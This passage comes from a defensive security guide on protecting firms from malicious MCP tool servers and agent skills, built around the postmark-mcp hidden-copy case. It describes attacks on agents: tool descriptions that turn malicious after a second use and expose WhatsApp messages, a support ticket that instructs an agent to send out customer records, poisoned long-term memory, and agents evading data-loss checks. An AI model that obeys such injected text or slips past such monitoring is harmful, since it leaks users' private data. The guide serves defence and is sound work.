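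A list of approved tools keeps out unknown tools, imitations and the deprecated servers that coding agents install on their own. It doesn't help when a tool on the list turns harmful, unless the entry also pins the version. Listing a tool by name alone isn't enough, because some programs look up the name in public registries and load what they find. According to the NSA, attackers have used similar names to get their own code loaded.

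The main drawback of requiring approval for tools is delay. If approval takes two weeks, some employees will install the tool themselves. TechInformed cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 82% of enterprises had AI agents they hadn't known about. The company Token Security commissioned the survey, which counted agents rather than tools. Still, a firm can't keep a complete list of the tools its agents use if it doesn't know about all of its agents.

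### Narrow and short-lived credentials

Each tool should have its own key, which permits only what the tool needs and expires soon. The NSA reports that users gave the GitHub tool server blanket access to act for them, so a malicious or compromised tool could read their private repositories and publish the contents in public ones. A key that could only read one repository would have limited the exposure to that repository and prevented the tool from publishing the contents through GitHub.

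Short-lived keys help against a thief who copies a key and uses it later, because a key that expires after an hour is useless the next day. But they don't stop a harmful tool that is still running, because it gets a new key every hour, just as a harmless one would.

Narrow keys also take work. A firm with 50 employees who each use ten tools needs 500 keys, and if every key lasts one hour, it needs 4,000 new keys in an eight-hour day, so a program has to issue them. MCP helps little with this, because its specification doesn't require keys to expire and has no way for a client and server to agree on roles when they connect.

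Permission checks also have to happen at every call. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors describe a hypothetical support agent that checks permissions only when it starts. When an attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component, the agent still relies on the old decisions. The attacker can then use account-management functions that should have required a new check, and from there reaches the billing and refund agents.

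### Running local servers in isolation

A local tool server may run with the same access as the client that starts it. Isolation means the operating system restricts the server to a few files, programs and connections. The NSA names features that do this, such as AppContainers on Windows and seccomp, AppArmor and SELinux on Linux. The accountant's mail tool would get its own key, one folder and a connection to the mail service. It couldn't open the tax folder, read passwords saved in the browser or connect to other machines in the office.

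Isolation is a strong defence against tools that search a computer for secrets. The program in the skills.sh campaign would have found very few credentials in a well-isolated environment. But isolation doesn't affect what a tool does with access it legitimately has.

Skills are harder to isolate because the agent itself carries out their instructions. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenClaw's agents can directly use the files, command line and browser of the machine they run on. To isolate a skill, a firm would have to isolate the whole agent, which would remove part of the reason for running it on that machine.

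Every legitimate need also requires an exception to the limits on access. A tool that sorts documents has to read them, and someone has to decide which ones. Errico and colleagues add that separating networks gives limited protection when one agent is connected to tool servers on both sides, because the agent can carry data between them.

A firm can't isolate a remote server's code, because it runs on the publisher's machines. The NSA recommends local servers for private data. A local server keeps the data off the publisher's machines but runs the publisher's code on the firm's own, so the advice makes most sense if the firm also isolates the server.

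### Egress control

Egress control limits the outside addresses to which a program can send data. In practice, the tool's traffic goes through a filtering proxy, which blocks connections to any address not on a list. The NSA recommends that the list specify web addresses and access methods.

GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Contentful/Mcp-Tools package* (2026) describes a flaw in the tool server for Contentful, a service for managing website content. Two of the server's tools let the model choose which machine they contacted, and they attached the server's access token to every request. An attacker who could influence the model's choice could therefore have the token sent to their own machine. A proxy that allowed only Contentful's addresses would block the connection before the token left.

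The method fails when the data can leave through a permitted service. A tool that copies private code into a public GitHub repository contacts only GitHub, which a programmer's tool needs to reach anyway. Data loss prevention systems search outgoing traffic for confidential material, but Shen and colleagues note that agents often evade those that don't inspect the contents of MCP messages.

A short list of allowed addresses can also break useful functions. The real `postmark-mcp` accepted web addresses for attachments and downloaded the files itself. A firm that let the tool contact only Postmark would have lost this function, unless it also allowed the addresses where it stored its files.

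### A gateway that checks each call

A gateway is a program between the client and the tool servers that forwards only calls that meet the firm's rules. It can block unlisted tools, compare tool definitions with the approved versions, limit the number of calls per hour and check the inputs. In the Contentful case, it could reject any call that specified an unfamiliar machine. Since all calls go through it, the gateway is also a good place to keep logs.

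Errico and colleagues propose that an organisation enforce its rules at a single gateway. All three work for companies in the security or MCP business. The NSA is more cautious. It describes MCP-aware security proxies as limited and "still maturing", and advises particular care with sensitive data. Because a gateway handles every call, a flaw in it could expose the data of all the tools at once.

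Limits on the number of calls give weak protection by themselves, because a single call can trigger actions in several services. A gateway covers only the calls that go through it. A local server normally exchanges messages with the client inside one machine, so the firm has to run the gateway on that machine too or move the server. Above all, the gateway checks only a tool's inputs and outputs, so a harmful tool can act between those checks.

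### Human approval

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors recommend human approval for actions that have a large effect or are hard to undo, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting important records. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

People who get many approval requests may stop reading them. Shen and colleagues call this *consent fatigue* and list it among their 38 threats. The six agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, but they don't give a figure for how many requests a person can judge properly. The researcher Gal Weizman's claim that every developer clicks "Trust" is also an impression rather than a measurement.

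Fatigue is still likely, even though each approval is quick. If the accountant sends 20 emails a day and spends ten seconds on each request, approval takes only about three minutes a day. Over 220 working days, however, there would be 4,400 requests, perhaps without a single one that deserved a refusal. If the client asked for approval only when an email was going to an address the firm had never written to, and one email in 20 did, there would be 220 requests a year, each about something slightly unusual. The accountant would probably read these more carefully, though neither guide cites a test of this.

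The agencies also suggest having a second agent check new tasks against the firm's policy. Fatigue wouldn't affect it, but the same hostile text that misleads the first agent might mislead it too, and it can't check anything that doesn't appear in the call.

### Keeping private data and outward channels apart

An agent can leak data even when none of its tools is malicious, for instance when a stranger's support ticket contains an instruction to send out customer records. Such a leak requires private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out, all in the same session. Errico and colleagues call this combination the "lethal trifecta", a term from Simon Willison.

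Removing any one of the three stops this kind of attack. The NSA recommends grouping tools by how sensitive their data is, so that a weather tool, for example, isn't in the same group as one that reads health records.

Separation also protects trusted tools from harmful ones. The NSA describes an experiment in which researchers connected a malicious tool server to a client that already had a trusted WhatsApp tool. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages. The server showed a harmless description at first and switched to the malicious one after its second use, so a check at installation would have missed it. If the two tools had run in separate sessions, the model using WhatsApp would not have read the malicious description.

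Many useful tasks require an agent to read untrusted text, access private data and send messages, so withholding any one of these abilities is a serious limitation. Answering a customer's question about an invoice, for example, means reading the customer's message, looking up the account and sending a reply. A firm can split this task between two sessions. The first reads the message and outputs only an invoice number and a question type from a fixed list, and the second looks up the account and sends the reply. This protects the second session because the customer's words never reach it, but it works only for questions that fit the list.

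Organisations also need to keep each session's memory separate. OpenClaw's agents keep a long-term memory, and Wang and colleagues explain that hostile text stored there can influence tasks long after its source has gone.

### The mail tool under a loose and a tight set-up

Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) includes the full code of version 1.0.18, one of the harmful versions of `postmark-mcp`. Readers can therefore trace an invoice through the tool and see where each measure would have applied.

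Suppose a firm sends 20 invoices a day with this tool. In the loose set-up, the start command fetches the newest version of the server, which runs with all the accountant's access. The server uses the firm's only Postmark key, which the web shop also needs for order confirmations. The accountant has turned off the client's approval prompt for emails.

The model calls the tool `sendEmail` with the customer's address, a subject and the text. The tool copies these into a message, adds the hidden recipient and sends it through Postmark's own software library. Postmark delivers the invoice to both addresses. The tool then reports success, with the message number, the customer's address and the subject. Its log contains the same three details, so neither the model nor the accountant has any sign of the extra copy.

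Koi published its warning after eight days, by which time the stranger would have had 160 of the firm's emails. If the firm had taken another ten days to react, the total would have reached 360.

In the tight set-up, the same firm uses every measure described above, plus a rule on recipients:

| Measure | In the tight set-up | Does it stop the hidden copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted-tool list | The tool is listed and has an owner | No, if the owner approved it |
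| Narrow credentials | The tool has its own key, which can only send email | No, because sending email is the tool's job |
| Isolation | The tool can't read the accountant's other files | No, because it doesn't need them |
| Egress control | The tool can contact only Postmark | No, because the copy goes to Postmark along with the original |
| Gateway | The firm checks every call to the tool | No, because the call contains only the customer's address |
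| Human approval | The accountant confirms each new address | No, for the same reason |
| Separate sessions | The session has no other private data | No, but the tool gets only the invoices |
| Recipient rule | The firm checks each message after it leaves the tool | Yes |

Only the recipient rule works, because the tool adds the hidden address after the call and before the message reaches Postmark. Blocking outgoing traffic to giftshop.club, as Snyk advised, wouldn't have stopped the copies either.

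The firm needs to enforce this rule somewhere the tool's publisher doesn't control. The cleanest solution is for the firm to run its own small mail program, which holds the Postmark key. The tool passes each message to this program, which checks the recipients before sending it. But `postmark-mcp` had no setting for sending messages anywhere except Postmark, so the firm would have had to modify the tool, choose another one, or run a proxy that decrypts the tool's traffic. It is easier to restrict recipients in the mail service itself, if the service allows it.

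The rule can be as simple as "one recipient per message and no hidden copies". It would have blocked the first invoice sent with the harmful version, so the stranger would have received nothing, and the failure would have alerted the tool's owner a week before Koi's warning. This is inferred from the code rather than tested in a trial, and it assumes that the owner investigates the failure rather than just loosening the rule to get the invoices out.

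An attacker who expected this rule could send the copy as a separate email. A rule that allows only addresses from the customer list would catch that too, but someone would have to keep the list up to date, and an attacker could get onto it by becoming a customer. A harmful tool could also keep the recipients the same and change the bank account number in the invoice. To catch this, the mail program would have to compare the whole message with the text in the original call, and harmless formatting changes would cause false alarms.

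A firm that can't block messages can still check every night whether the recipients in the gateway's log match those in the mail service's log. With this check, the stranger would have received about 20 emails instead of 160.

If the mail tool is a remote server, the publisher's machine contacts Postmark directly, so the firm cannot place its own check between them. Only setting a restriction at the mail service or comparing the logs would help.

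The other measures are still worth having, because an attacker can choose another method. Egress control would have stopped the publisher from sending the copies straight to a web server, and isolation would have stopped it from searching the laptop for passwords. These measures also determine how much work the firm has to do once it learns of the problem.

### Finding out who runs the harmful version

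A public warning usually names a package and its harmful versions. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a machine-readable database entry from the day after Koi's report, lists `postmark-mcp` as malicious from version 1.0.16. A firm with an inventory of its tools and versions, as the NSA recommends, can automatically check it against such entries.

However, version numbers can mislead, so a hash of the installed files is more reliable. The package file that Snyk reproduces for version 1.0.18 gives the version as 1.0.14, and the server's code reports version 1.0.0 to clients. If Snyk reproduced the right file, an inventory based on either number would have listed the machine as safe.

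The inventory will also miss tools that people installed without asking. The NSA recommends scanning the network regularly for unauthorised tool servers, because servers can change the port they accept connections on. But `postmark-mcp` communicated with the client on the same machine without opening a port, so a network scan would have missed it. To find such servers, the firm has to read the clients' settings files on every computer.

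### Switching the tool off

An organisation needs a way to stop a tool everywhere at once, even before finding every copy. Blocking the tool at the gateway stops only the calls that go through the gateway. If the tool depends on an outside service, cancelling its key for that service is more thorough. `postmark-mcp` tests its key with Postmark at startup and quits if the test fails, and a copy already running can't send anything without a valid key. Cancelling the key would therefore have stopped even the copies on laptops that nobody had checked.

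Cancelling the key is easy in the tight set-up, where the tool has its own. In the loose set-up, cancelling it would also stop the web shop's order confirmations, so somebody would probably want to discuss it first, and the copying would continue in the meantime.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors recommend rules that automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. This could save hours at night or at weekends, but a false alarm would interrupt real work.

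### Working out what the tool did

The firm then has to find out which data the tool exposed, and it can't trust the tool's own records. The NSA recommends logging every call with its exact inputs, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. A firm should also keep each version of the tool's definition, and the agent must not be able to alter any of these records. The six agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them.

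Detailed logs can considerably narrow what a firm must assume it lost. In version 1.0.18, the harmful line is in `sendEmail` but not in the server's other mail tool, `sendEmailWithTemplate`, which fills in a stored template. If the same is true of all the harmful versions, a firm whose logs show only template emails lost none of them to this attack. Without logs, it would have to assume that the attacker had every email it sent through the server.

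These logs contain the same invoices and customer details the firm wants to protect, so the firm must restrict access to them too. The logs also get large, and the agencies warn that much of the content is repetitive and hard to search.

### Replacing credentials and removing the tool

The firm has to replace every credential the tool could reach, whether or not there is evidence of theft. For `postmark-mcp`, Snyk lists the Postmark keys and any passwords, access tokens or reset links that appeared in the emails. In the loose set-up, the firm also has to replace any credentials the accountant's account could open, such as saved browser passwords and keys for other services. In the tight set-up, the tool could reach only its own key and whatever was in the emails.

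The firm should cancel the old keys at once, but it should install new ones only after it has removed the harmful tool, or else do so from a machine that never had it. If the tool is still running on the machine where the firm puts the new keys, it can take those too. The firm can't undo the loss of the emails, so it may have to tell its customers.

The firm also has to remove the installed copies itself by stopping the running server, deleting its entry from the client's settings, clearing stored copies of the package and checking for scheduled jobs. Otherwise the harmful code may start again, as the LiteLLM malware did on the FutureSearch engineer's laptop. Snyk advises checking for other packages from the same publisher, whose npm account had 31 of them.

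The NSA recommends internal catalogues because they let a firm offer its employees only approved tool servers. But a catalogue's copy of a server remains available after the public registry has deleted the original, so an employee could install the harmful version weeks later unless the firm deletes its copy too.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors advise organisations to test their response plans in advance. In a simple test for tools, the firm picks a harmless tool, pretends that a warning about it has just come out, and measures how long it takes to list every machine that has it, stop it everywhere and replace its keys.
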